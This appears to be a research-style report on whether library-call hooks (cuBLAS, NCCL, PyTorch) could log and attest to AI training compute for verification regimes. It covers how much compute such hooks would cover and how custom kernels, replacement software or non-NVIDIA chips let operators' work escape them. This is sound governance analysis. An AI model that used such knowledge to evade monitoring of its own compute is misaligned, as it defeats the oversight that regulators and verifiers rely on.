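# Software chokepoints in machine learning compute: can library calls support usage attestation, and what code avoids them?

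## What is usage attestation, and what lies between a training program and the chip?

Usage attestation is signed evidence of what a chip has computed, in a form an outsider can check. The chips are accelerators, processors such as NVIDIA's H100 that do the arithmetic of machine learning. The operator runs the chips, and the evidence is for the verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor or another government. The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and includes claims about how much compute a training run used among those worth checking.

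Verifiers often ask whether a cluster trained a model above some compute threshold. Compute here means the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate of these operations per second. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, so a run of that size takes about 1.16 million chip-days at peak speed, or nearly four months on 10,000 chips. Real clusters run below peak speed, so they take longer.

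A visitor to the data centre would have trouble answering the question, because training, inference (running finished models) and some scientific simulations use the same machines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who reports using 80% of a facility for inference and 20% for training while using all of it to train one model. A developer could also report one long run as several unrelated short ones.

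The software does differ between these cases, and the most direct way to tell them apart is to read the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors with access to large amounts of code could classify workloads with little new technology, but this would reduce privacy and security. A log of library calls would show inspectors less of what the software does. Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which programs commonly request through a handful of libraries. Each request includes the sizes of the matrices, from which the number of operations can be calculated. A hook is code added at a point where these requests pass, to record, permit or block them. That point is a chokepoint if most of the relevant computation has to pass through it.

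A software hook could also be deployed sooner than new hardware, because it could run on chips that are already installed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with purpose-built monitoring hardware would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work.

A FLOP total is the simplest usage claim to request. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute accounting, which measures how much work a chip did, from workload classification, which separates training from other uses, and from detailed checks on the model or dataset. Library calls are most directly relevant to compute accounting. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that an agreement between powers such as the United States and China would need more than aggregates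 like total training FLOPs or the split between training and inference.

### Logging, attestation and enforcement

A hook in a library could serve three purposes, and a design that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

Logging means recording what passes through the hook. The reader of a log is normally the operator, who wants it to be right, so the log needs only accuracy and good coverage (the share of all computation that passes through the hook). Tools of this kind already exist. O'Gara and colleagues write that NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between accelerators, and DCGM, its tool for managing clusters, give operators rich information about how a cluster is configured. They think such software may be the easiest route when the operator is friendly. They doubt that a government could mandate it and rely on it for secure enforcement, because tampering might be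 easy.

Attestation is needed when the reader of a usage record has reason to distrust the operator. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, models the operator as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The record therefore needs a guarantee of origin. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys and shares the public key in advance. It then signs its measurements with the private key, so anyone with the public key can confirm which device they came from.

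The record must also be complete, omitting nothing that the device did. A signature doesn't help here, because an operator can hand over a genuine log of only half the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework around this distinction. It separates checking that declared uses of compute were what the operator declared from checking that there were no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A library log naturally provides evidence about declared work.

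Enforcement means preventing forbidden work from running. The hook must allow or block a computation before it starts, and the chip must be unable to run the computation unless the hook allows it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separates enforcement from verification. In its scheme, a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, and separate "operating licences" shut the chip down if, for example, the user refuses to take part. Chip makers have done something similar for commercial reasons. Shavit notes that NVIDIA used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

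Verification and promises about future use require different enclosures around the chip. Petrie and Aarne hold that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because an operator who opens many of them will leave traces for an inspector to find. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, because traces won't deter an operator who no longer cares about being caught.

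Even when secure hardware attests to the monitoring software, developers can still run other software that has no monitoring in it. Petrie and Aarne infer from this that software could verify how people have used hardware but could not enforce limits on its use. They seem right about enforcement, but software can verify use only for the hours when the monitored software was running. For the remaining hours, the verifier needs some other account of what the chip was doing. Without one, the signed record doesn't settle the threshold question.

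### One matrix multiplication, from Python to silicon

The guarantees a library hook can provide depend on the layers above and below it. A training program runs on an ordinary processor, the host, which issues work to the accelerator, the device. A program that runs on the device is called a GPU kernel, a term unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. A launch is the host's request that the device run one GPU kernel.

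Suppose one layer of a language model has to multiply a matrix of M rows and K columns, holding the intermediate values for a batch of text, by a matrix of K rows and N columns, holding the layer's weights. The result has M × N entries, and each takes about K multiplications and K additions, so the cost is

2 × M × N × K FLOPs.

When all three sizes are 8,192, this comes to 1.1 × 10^12 operations, which an H100 running at peak speed does in roughly a millisecond. A run of 10^26 operations equals about 90 trillion such multiplications.

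On a machine with NVIDIA accelerators the request descends through these layers:

| Layer | Example | Who wrote it | Who can replace it | Does the device check a signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | Open-source projects begun at Meta and Google | Operator | No |
| Vendor library or compiler | cuBLAS (library), XLA (compiler) | NVIDIA, closed source; an open-source project begun at Google | Operator | No |
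| Runtime | CUDA runtime | NVIDIA, closed source | Operator | No |
| User-space driver | CUDA driver library | NVIDIA, closed source | Operator | No |
| Operating-system driver | NVIDIA's Linux driver modules | NVIDIA, with source code public since 2022 | Operator, with administrator rights | No, though the operating system can |
| Firmware | Code of the GPU System Processor | NVIDIA, closed source | NVIDIA | Yes |
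| Arithmetic units | Tensor cores | NVIDIA, as circuits | Nobody, after manufacture | Nothing to sign |

The researcher writes the multiplication as a line of Python. For each operation, PyTorch, the most widely used framework, looks up and calls the routine that fits the device and number format. JAX instead passes a whole function to the XLA compiler, which may merge several operations and chooses, for each multiplication, whether to call the vendor library or generate its own GPU kernel. The same multiplication can therefore produce a library call in one program but not in another.

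A matrix multiplication call to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, specifies the dimensions M, N and K, the number format, and the addresses of the three matrices in device memory. The library then picks one of its many ready-made GPU kernels to suit the sizes and the chip. There is good reason to propose a software hook here, because this is the last interface in the stack where the request is still explicitly a matrix multiplication. The layers below receive only a program to run and its arguments.

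The runtime launches the chosen GPU kernel by placing a request in a queue. The request specifies the kernel, the number of parallel threads and the arguments. The host usually carries on without waiting for the result.

The user-space driver, a library inside the program's own process, translates the launch into commands for the particular chip. If the GPU kernel arrives in an intermediate form, this driver also compiles it to machine code. It then writes the commands into a queue that the device reads directly. The operating-system driver is the privileged software that starts the device, allocates its memory and keeps programs apart. It sets up the queue beforehand but takes no part in ordinary launches, so it is a worse place to count multiplications than its position in the table suggests.

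Firmware runs on small processors inside the device. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each GPU, according to Petrie and Aarne. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the operating-system driver and has access to everything on the chip. At the bottom, the tensor cores multiply small blocks of numbers, following the GPU kernel's instructions. Nothing in a block shows whether it belongs to a training run, a chatbot's answer or a weather forecast.

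A large model does not fit on one device, so a training program also makes collective calls, which are library calls that exchange or sum data across many accelerators. For example, after each device works out how the weights should change based on its share of the batch, one collective call adds up the results across the cluster. On NVIDIA machines these calls usually go to NCCL, which launches its own GPU kernels to move the data. They matter to a verifier because the threshold applies to the whole run, and the verifier can't tell from one chip's count how many others were working on the same model.

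NVIDIA does not publish the source code of cuBLAS, so an operator would find the library laborious to alter. But closed source does not give NVIDIA control over how the device is used, because every part of the device works without cuBLAS. Petrie and Aarne write that software "can be easily modified or replaced". Firmware is harder to replace on a device with Secure Boot (a check at start-up), which loads only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature.

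GPU kernels run on the device, but they count as unsigned code because the firmware does not check who compiled them. Shavit considered a variant, which he calls more invasive, in which a server that the verifier trusts would check and sign the code for each chip before the firmware let it run, much as Apple's devices run only signed apps. Currently, the operator in practice controls every layer where a library hook could sit. The signed layer could in principle keep a record, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the observation that current GPUs expose little telemetry an outsider could trust.

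### Where the idea comes from

Shavit's design, which started most of this discussion, puts its log in the firmware. The firmware interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in device memory to the host. It also keeps a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that the operator cannot later match with different data. Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, and the operator must produce a record of the training run that explains each fingerprint they find.

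Large runs require little sampling. Shavit calculates that for an operator with 100,000 H100s, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. This assumes that the firmware actually takes one snapshot per chip every ten days.

Shavit's paper mentions libraries only in footnotes. In one, Shavit suggests modifying the standard libraries that generate chip-level training code, such as PyTorch, so that a verifier can more easily find the weights in memory. In another, he suggests that compilers for other kinds of code could sign their output, which would help distinguish exempt work from training. Both changes would make the firmware's log easier to interpret, but the firmware would still keep the log.

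The 2024 reports also focused on hardware. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. A report from RAND, the American research institute, examined what chips already measure. According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 has counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, and added logic could let a licence set maximum values for them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed a licence check that could be delivered as a firmware update, possibly within a year on chips that already had the necessary security features.

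*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, proposed putting a second, secure processor beside the accelerator. In one option, this processor would be a chokepoint that all executable instructions must pass through before they can load. It could then analyse the computation in advance, for instance to find its maximum FLOP count. The memo required that no technically viable method, including sophisticated physical tampering, could bypass the check without leaving the device permanently inoperable. No library comes near that standard, and the memo did not propose using one.

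Nobody appears to have published the library-call proposal in full, with a list of the calls to hook, the fields to record, the party that signs the record, and a way to account for work that never enters the library. Several texts come close to parts of it.

porby (2023), in *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, wanted hardware authentication so that only properly signed drivers would run, and chips that stop working without a periodic green light from a regulator. The hardware or driver "could self-report on some kinds of usage patterns", but only as a supplement to audits in which people inspect the machines. This is enforcement at the driver, with logging as an afterthought. An undated later post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, would put a compliance check into CUDA, NVIDIA's programming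 platform, so that a GPU refuses to load a model without a safety certificate. That is close to the right layer, but the check would ask which model is loading and would keep no account of use. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* sounds from its title like the missing proposal and turns out to be something else. It has the verifier send cryptographic challenges that keep the chip's memory full, so that little room remains for undeclared work, and it concedes that the problem may not be well motivated when two rival governments could simply set up the machines together.

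Among proposals for governments, those from 2025 come closest to usage attestation through library calls. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how trusted system software, with access to GPU kernels and memory, could verify what code a chip is running when the operator may be disguising it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that PyTorch or CUDA graphs (an NVIDIA feature for submitting many GPU operations together) could carry declarations of what a workload is about to compute, which a separate processor would check. They also describe hardware that developers can reach only through a framework with a limited set of APIs (the calls a library offers to programs), with the verification logic built into those calls. The framework might require developers to state a model's size before training it, and could leave out whatever would make a forbidden workload possible.

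This is the strictest form of the library hook, and it depends on programs reaching the chip only through the framework. Petrie and Aarne describe software as easy to replace, so something below the framework, in the firmware or in added hardware, would have to close off every other path to the chip. They also see a difficulty inside the framework. Adapting PyTorch might be less work than starting afresh, but its programmers did not write it to withstand an attack by the people who run it.

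## How much machine learning compute runs through a few library calls?

The case for a library hook depends on matrix multiplication dominating machine learning compute. But a hook covers only the library it sits in, and even operators who are not trying to avoid the hook may do much of their arithmetic in other software.

### Four kinds of share

Four different percentages come up in this discussion, and people often confuse them:

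- **Share of FLOPs by operation** is the fraction of all floating-point operations that belong to matrix multiplications, whatever software performs them.
- **Share of FLOPs by library** is the fraction that one library's GPU kernels perform. For a log of compute, this is the coverage of a hook in that library.
- **Share of GPU time** is the fraction of the device's working time that a kind of GPU kernel takes up.
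- **Share of launches** is the fraction of the host's requests that ask for that kind of GPU kernel.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) profiles one pass through a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many small networks ("experts") and sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to only a few of them. The pass launches seven GPU kernels and takes 1,262 microseconds. Two of the kernels are matrix multiplications, which take 492 microseconds each. The other five choose experts, move data and apply a simple function to each number. Matrix multiplication's share therefore varies widely by measure, at 29% of the launches, 78% of the GPU time and almost all of the FLOPs. But both multiplications come from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source templates for building GPU kernels, so a hook in cuBLAS, which is also an NVIDIA product, would record none of this layer's work.

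To check a compute threshold, the verifier needs each library's share of FLOPs. GPU time matters when the verifier compares a log with the hours the chips ran. The number of kernel launches is a poor measure of compute, and a log that sampled launches at random would mostly record small operations.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* reports that matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models, attributing the figure to "empirical workload analyses" and citing two papers. The paper proposes matrix-multiplication puzzles to test whether a chip's tensor cores are busy, so the share of operations is the right measure for its purpose.

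*Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of a language model could run on hardware that computes with light. The team ran samples of a model's multiplications on a prototype optical device and simulated the rest. They concluded that linear operations are the "overwhelming majority" of the computation even in smaller models. They calculated this breakdown from the dimensions of a range of models, some of them hypothetical. Because the paper is about optical hardware, it does not cover which library would perform the multiplications on a GPU.

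The other paper cited for the dominance of matrix multiplication, *BitDecoding* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2025), presents faster GPU kernels for generating text from long inputs. It measures latency and throughput but gives no percentage of FLOPs by operation. Its kernels extend FlashAttention, a widely used attention library, with code in CUDA, CUTLASS, a kernel language called TileLang and NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, so their matrix multiplication runs outside cuBLAS. The paper also notes that two earlier systems, Atom and QServe, did this multiplication on the GPU's general-purpose cores and left the tensor cores idle.

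There is better evidence for the claim about operations. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, analysed the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model, in PyTorch on NVIDIA V100s:

| Kind of operation | Share of FLOPs | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-by-element operations | 0.03% | 13.5% |

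As a share of arithmetic, then, 90% is if anything too low. Matrix multiplication's share of the time is much smaller because a GPU calculates far faster than it fetches numbers from memory, and the last two kinds of operation do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch. On this layer, an honest operator's chips would spend more than a third of their time on something other than matrix multiplication, so a verifier who compares a log with elapsed time could not treat a gap of that size as a sign of hidden work.

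None of these figures is broken down by library. *Evaluation of Computational and Power Performance in Matrix Multiplication Methods and Libraries* (Torres, Barrios and Denneulin, 2024) lists three ways to multiply matrices on NVIDIA's tensor cores: cuBLAS, CUTLASS, and WMMA, an interface for programming the tensor cores directly in CUDA code. cuBLAS was the fastest GPU method in the paper's tests, which is a good reason for ordinary programs to call it. But if every program switched to CUTLASS, matrix multiplication would still make up over 90% of FLOPs, and none of it would run through cuBLAS.

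### The arithmetic of one transformer layer

Even when a program uses cuBLAS wherever it can, some of its matrix multiplication usually happens outside the library. The amount depends on the length of the text the model is processing.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, in which every token draws information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the operations in a layer. Let h be the layer's width (how many numbers represent each token) and s the number of tokens in the sequence. The rule that a multiplication costs 2 × M × N × K then gives the following for one forward pass over one sequence:

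| Step | Matrices multiplied | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | s × h by h × 3h | 6sh² |
| Score every token against every other | s × h by h × s | 2s²h |
| Combine values according to the scores | s × s by s × h | 2s²h |
| Project the result | s × h by h × h | 2sh² |
| Feed-forward network | s × h by h × 4h, then back to h | 16sh² |

The total is 24sh² + 4s²h. The terms in sh² are multiplications by the model's weights and grow in proportion to the length of the text. The two terms in s²h, together called the attention core, grow with its square. Their share of the total is

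4s²h ÷ (24sh² + 4s²h) = s ÷ (6h + s).

For a model with h = 8,192, the share rises as follows:

| Sequence length (tokens) | Attention core | Multiplications by weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4% | 96% |
| 8,192 | 14% | 86% |
| 32,768 | 40% | 60% |
| 131,072 | 73% | 27% |
| 1,048,576 | 96% | 4% |

The two halves are equal at s = 6h, or 49,152 tokens. Training doesn't change the proportions in this count, because the Megatron-LM paper multiplies the whole layer's compute by four to include the backward pass (which works out how to adjust the weights) and a repeat of the forward pass that saves memory.

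The attention core usually runs in a fused GPU kernel, which performs several steps in a single launch. FlashAttention processes the queries, keys and values in small tiles, and it computes the scores, normalises them and combines the values in the same kernel, so it never has to store the full s × s table of scores in the GPU's main memory. The program makes no cuBLAS call for either of the attention core's matrix multiplications. If cuBLAS handles everything else, a hook on cuBLAS covers the share shown in the table's right-hand column, which falls from 86% at 8,192 tokens to 27% at 131,072.

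In a model that generates text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of the attention scores are unnecessary. A GPU kernel that skips them halves the attention core's computation and reduces its share to s ÷ (12h + s), or 8% at 8,192 tokens and 57% at 131,072. Developers have tended to do most of their training on short sequences and lengthen them near the end. The loss of coverage is therefore probably worse for inference on long documents than for most of a training run.

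A second hook, on the attention library, would recover much of the loss if everyone used the same library. But Du and colleagues compare their kernels with five other implementations of attention, so the verifier would need several hooks and would have to keep the list of them up to date.

Newer designs also change the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention layers that compress groups of earlier tokens into single entries. In some of these layers, each token attends to only a fixed number k of the entries, so k roughly replaces s in the formula, and the attention core no longer comes to dominate the FLOPs as the text gets longer. (A preliminary step still scores each token against all the compressed entries, but in fast 4-bit arithmetic.) This lowers attention's share of FLOPs, but attention still runs outside the vendor library because an unusual design needs its own GPU kernels.

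### Ordinary PyTorch programs on NVIDIA chips

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring how much machine learning compute runs through a few library calls. To find out how much of a program's running time AI-written GPU kernels could improve, the paper profiles seven workloads and sorts their GPU kernels by type. One category contains the kernels it classes as already optimal, which are cuBLAS matrix multiplications, FlashAttention, and convolutions from cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural-network library.

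| Workload | Use | Time in cuBLAS, FlashAttention and cuDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | Inference | 85.9% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | Inference | 79.8% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | Training | 64.4% |
| Recommender (DLRM) | Inference | 37.4% |
| Recommender (DLRM) | Training | 32.5% |
| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | Inference | 36.8% |
| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | Training | 29.0% |

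The abstract's range of 80–86% for transformers covers only inference. In training, the optimizer step, which updates every weight, takes another 18.2% of the time. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this step reads and writes about 88 gigabytes but does little arithmetic, so its share of the time is much larger than its share of the FLOPs.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, four cuBLAS kernels took 82.8% of the running time. This strongly supports the chokepoint idea, since anyone who runs a large language model in ordinary PyTorch on short texts sends most of the arithmetic through one NVIDIA library. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the time outside the three libraries shrinks as the model grows, which helps a verifier who cares most about the largest models. Their evidence is narrow, though, because they used one machine with A100s and one batch size for each workload, and they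 identified GPU kernels by name.

Recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements, fit the premise less well. *Building a Performance Model for Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training on GPUs* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a study with several authors from Meta, notes that PyTorch relies on cuBLAS for the dense layers of these models. But no single operation dominated the GPU's working time, because looking up entries in large tables, copying data and joining data all took substantial shares. The GPU could also be active for as little as 40% of the training time. Recommenders are unlikely to reach a threshold meant for frontier language models, but they use the same kinds of chip, so a verifier who has to account for every chip-hour would find many hours with few FLOPs in the log.

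### What DeepSeek runs

An efficiency gain of a few per cent on a large training run can save enough money to pay for a team of engineers, so the developers with the largest runs have the strongest reason to replace vendor code. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusual amount about how it does so.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s using HAI-LLM, a framework its engineers wrote "from the ground up", according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). They also wrote their own GPU kernels for all-to-all communication, which carries tokens to the model's experts on other machines and back. In early 2025 DeepSeek released its communication library, DeepEP, and a matrix library, DeepGEMM. The first version of DeepGEMM had one core GPU kernel of about 300 lines, which the library compiles at runtime. DeepSeek tested it on the matrix sizes that V3 and a related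 model, R1, use in inference, and reported that it matched or beat expert-tuned libraries across various sizes.

DeepSeek went further with its next generation, V4, whose design would have required hundreds of PyTorch's small built-in operations. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that fused GPU kernels written in TileLang replaced the vast majority of them. For the mixture-of-experts layers, the company wrote MegaMoE, a single GPU kernel that fetches tokens from other devices, performs both stages of the experts' matrix multiplication and sends the results back. It starts calculating for one group of experts while data for the next group is still arriving. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times over good unfused versions in general inference, and up to 1.96 times where delay matters most.

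MegaMoE performs multiplications and transfers data between devices inside a GPU kernel that calls neither cuBLAS nor NCCL, so a hook in cuBLAS would miss the multiplications and a hook in NCCL would miss the transfers.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most layers of V4.1-Flash, a successor model, ran in only 15 GPU kernels when reading a prompt and 11 when generating text. The main kernels come from the DeepGEMM, FlashMLA, TileKernels and DeepSelect libraries. The share of launches is a poor guide to compute because fusion can cut the number of launches without changing the arithmetic.

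The dense layer analysed earlier gives a rough idea of the effect on coverage. If neither the feed-forward network nor the attention core runs through cuBLAS, the library handles at most 8sh² of the layer's 24sh² + 4s²h operations. At h = 8,192, that is 29% for a sequence of 8,192 tokens and 9% for one of 131,072. DeepSeek's models have a different shape, so these are not estimates for V4, but they show that moving just these two components out of cuBLAS can reduce a hook's coverage from most of the work to a minority of it.

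A handful of GPU kernels still does most of DeepSeek's arithmetic, and a hook in DeepGEMM might cover as much of it as a hook in cuBLAS covers for an ordinary PyTorch user. I think this concentration does not help much with attestation, because DeepSeek, the operator in this case, writes DeepGEMM and revises it for each new model, whereas NVIDIA writes cuBLAS for everyone. DeepGEMM is public, but others who run DeepSeek's models don't have to use it. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) presents another fused kernel for the same expert layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ran up to 5.17% faster than DeepGEMM's on eight NVIDIA B200s.

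DeepSeek may not be typical. It trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA weakened to comply with US export rules, so it had an extra reason to write efficient communication code. The leading American developers publish much less about their GPU kernels. They have the same financial motive and more engineers, so they probably rely on cuBLAS less heavily than the PyTorch programs that Agarwal and colleagues profiled, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

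### Chips that do not use CUDA

All the libraries discussed so far run on NVIDIA's CUDA platform, so a hook in any of them doesn't cover work on other chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which run code compiled by XLA. Amazon's Trainium also has its own compiler. AMD offers HIP, a close counterpart to CUDA, with a separate set of libraries. Huawei programs its Ascend chips in its AscendC language.

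DeepSeek's V4 models run on at least three of these platforms. DeepSeek tested its method for expert layers on NVIDIA and Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes inference on four AMD MI250 accelerators with custom HIP kernels. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C. To log this one family of models, a verifier would need a different hook for each platform.

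The Ascend report also profiles large-scale training in detail. One training step ran 206,503 compute kernels. Communication between chips took 52.2% of the device's kernel time. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the remaining time, more than ordinary and expert matrix multiplication combined. The two matrix operations therefore took at most about 12% of total kernel time, although they kept the chip's matrix units over 90% busy while they ran. The sparse-attention kernels spent most of their time moving data and computing which entries to fetch.

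This profile describes the system before the institute tuned it, when it achieved 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, counting only the model's own calculations. Tuning raised that to 34.22%, so the proportions will have changed. Still, using GPU time as a measure of compute can mislead, because a log of matrix multiplications could cover most of the FLOPs in such a run but barely an eighth of the GPU hours.

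The breakdown of communication time in the Ascend profile is more favorable to a hook on collective calls. Operations that sum or gather data across many devices took 48.4% of that time, and transfers between successive stages of the model took 36.7%. The exchange of tokens between experts, which DeepSeek has moved into custom kernels on NVIDIA chips, took only 14.5%. If other systems have a similar breakdown, a developer could write its own expert exchange and still leave most of the communication in standard calls.

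A hook's coverage of all AI compute is the average of its coverage on each platform, weighted by that platform's share of the compute. If NVIDIA chips did three-quarters of all AI computation and a CUDA hook covered 80% of the work on them, it would cover 60% overall. Outsiders can't be sure of the real shares, and sales figures are an imperfect guide because chips differ in speed and some may sit idle. The average may also be the wrong measure, because a threshold applies to individual training runs, and a CUDA hook covers none of a run on TPUs or Ascend chips, whatever NVIDIA's market share.

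### What a census would need

Nobody appears to have published a survey of which libraries perform the arithmetic across a large fleet of AI machines. The profiles above cover single machines, single models or single layers, and most report running time.

Companies can produce something close to a census of their own use. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes Meta's in-house accelerator, MTIA, and the spread of GPU-style kernels written in Triton, an open-source kernel language. Across Meta's production models that used Triton on the chip, Triton's share of layers and of running time both roughly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2025. This is the kind of breakdown by kernel source needed here, but the running-time figure leaves out matrix multiplication. DeepSeek has released profiling data from its own infrastructure, cited in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), but that is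 a sample from one developer.

A census would need to profile many machines at random times and record, for each GPU kernel, how long it ran, how many FLOPs it performed and which library launched it. The results would have to be reported separately for each make of chip and for the largest training runs, because a fleet-wide average could hide low coverage in the runs that a threshold targets. Only cloud providers and large developers could collect this data.

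Classifying GPU kernels by name would be good enough for a first attempt with a cooperative operator. Agarwal and colleagues classified at least 99.5% of the measured time in every profile this way, and had to correct one mistake. Names are useless against an operator who wants to mislead, because whoever writes a kernel also chooses its name. Comparing two totals would avoid this problem. An operator could use the H100's hardware counters to count every floating-point operation a chip performed over a week, and add up the FLOPs implied by the library calls over the same week. The hook's coverage is the library-call total divided by the hardware total, and a developer could measure it on its own cluster today.

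## What could a logging hook in those calls record?

To find slow or broken machines, companies with large training clusters already collect most of the numbers a usage log would need.

### What each call contains

What a hook can read depends on where it sits:

| Place | What the hook can read | What the call leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework operator (PyTorch) | Shape, number format and device of each input; the line of Python behind the request | Which GPU kernel will do the work |
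| Matrix library call (cuBLAS) | M, N and K; number format; memory addresses | Which layer or model the matrices belong to |
| Collective call (NCCL) | Type of operation; group of devices; amount of data | What the data represent |

*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracer that ByteDance built into NCCL. For each collective operation, it records the group of devices, the GPU, the operation's name and sequence number, the message size and timestamps. A verifier could use these fields to work out which accelerators were working together, which a matrix call doesn't show.

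A hook that only reads a call's arguments can record when the program requested a multiplication but not how long it took, because the host doesn't wait for the device. To time it, the hook can place markers in the device's queue before and after the GPU kernel, and the device records when it reaches each one. However, *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that NCCL uses its own queues, so markers in the default queue give a communication time close to zero.

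None of these calls shows what the computation is for. Two models with the same layer sizes produce the same matrix calls, even if one is trained on chemistry and the other on poetry. A framework hook could also record the names of layers and functions, but the developer chooses those names.

### Tracers that already run on large clusters

*Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Ant Group that comes close to a logging hook. The tool intercepts calls for matrix multiplication and communication. It records the layout of the inputs and the running time, and uses them to calculate the FLOP/s that each multiplication achieved, so it already has the FLOP count that a usage log needs. On 1,024 H800s it slowed language-model training by 0.43% on average and recommender training by 1.02%.

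Engineers have to register each C++ function before Flare can trace it, which suits Ant because the same team writes the functions and the tracer. Flare also measures how much of each training step the GPU spends on kernels outside its list. A verifier would want this number too, because it measures how much work the log leaves out, although in time rather than FLOPs.

ARGUS, Tencent's tracer, covers more kernels but records less about each one. It uses CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, to record the name, launch time, duration and queue of every GPU kernel, whichever library it came from. Tracing slowed training by 1–2%. The records don't include matrix sizes, so a verifier couldn't calculate FLOPs from them. A log could take sizes from a library hook and durations from CUPTI, which would also list the kernels that the hook missed.

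General-purpose profilers add far more overhead. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, PyTorch's own profiler lengthened each training step by 20–44% and eventually ran out of memory, and runs under NVIDIA's Nsight Systems failed before finishing. Deng and colleagues found that NPKit, which traces events inside collective operations, cut communication bandwidth by two-thirds. A low-overhead hook therefore has to record little about each call. The low overhead figures for Flare and ARGUS come from their own developers. The ARGUS overhead test used at most 32 GPUs, although Tencent has run the tool for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs.

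### From one entry to a run total

Take a multiplication with M = 8,192, K = 8,192 and N = 32,768. It is the first half of a feed-forward network in a model of width 8,192, applied to 8,192 tokens, and it costs

2 × 8,192 × 32,768 × 8,192 = 4.4 × 10^12 FLOPs.

An H100's peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit format, is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for dense matrices. NVIDIA also advertises a figure twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. At the dense peak, this multiplication takes about 4.4 milliseconds. A log entry might contain the accelerator's number, the start time, the three sizes, the format, and a duration of 6.3 milliseconds, which would be about 70% of peak speed.

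The duration provides a rough check on the sizes, since a duration of 2 milliseconds with these sizes would imply an impossibly fast chip. The check can raise false alarms because some algorithms get the same result with fewer operations. *FalconGEMM* (2026) presents such a method but still calculates its speed as 2MNK divided by time, to allow comparison with ordinary multiplication. The speed calculated this way can exceed the chip's peak.

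To get a run total, the verifier adds up the entries. Suppose a model has 80 layers of width 8,192 and trains on 10 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192:

| Step | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights, one layer, one sequence, forward pass | 1.32 × 10^13 |
| All 80 layers | 1.06 × 10^15 |
| With the backward pass, which costs twice as much | 3.17 × 10^15 |
| All 1.22 billion sequences | 3.9 × 10^24 |

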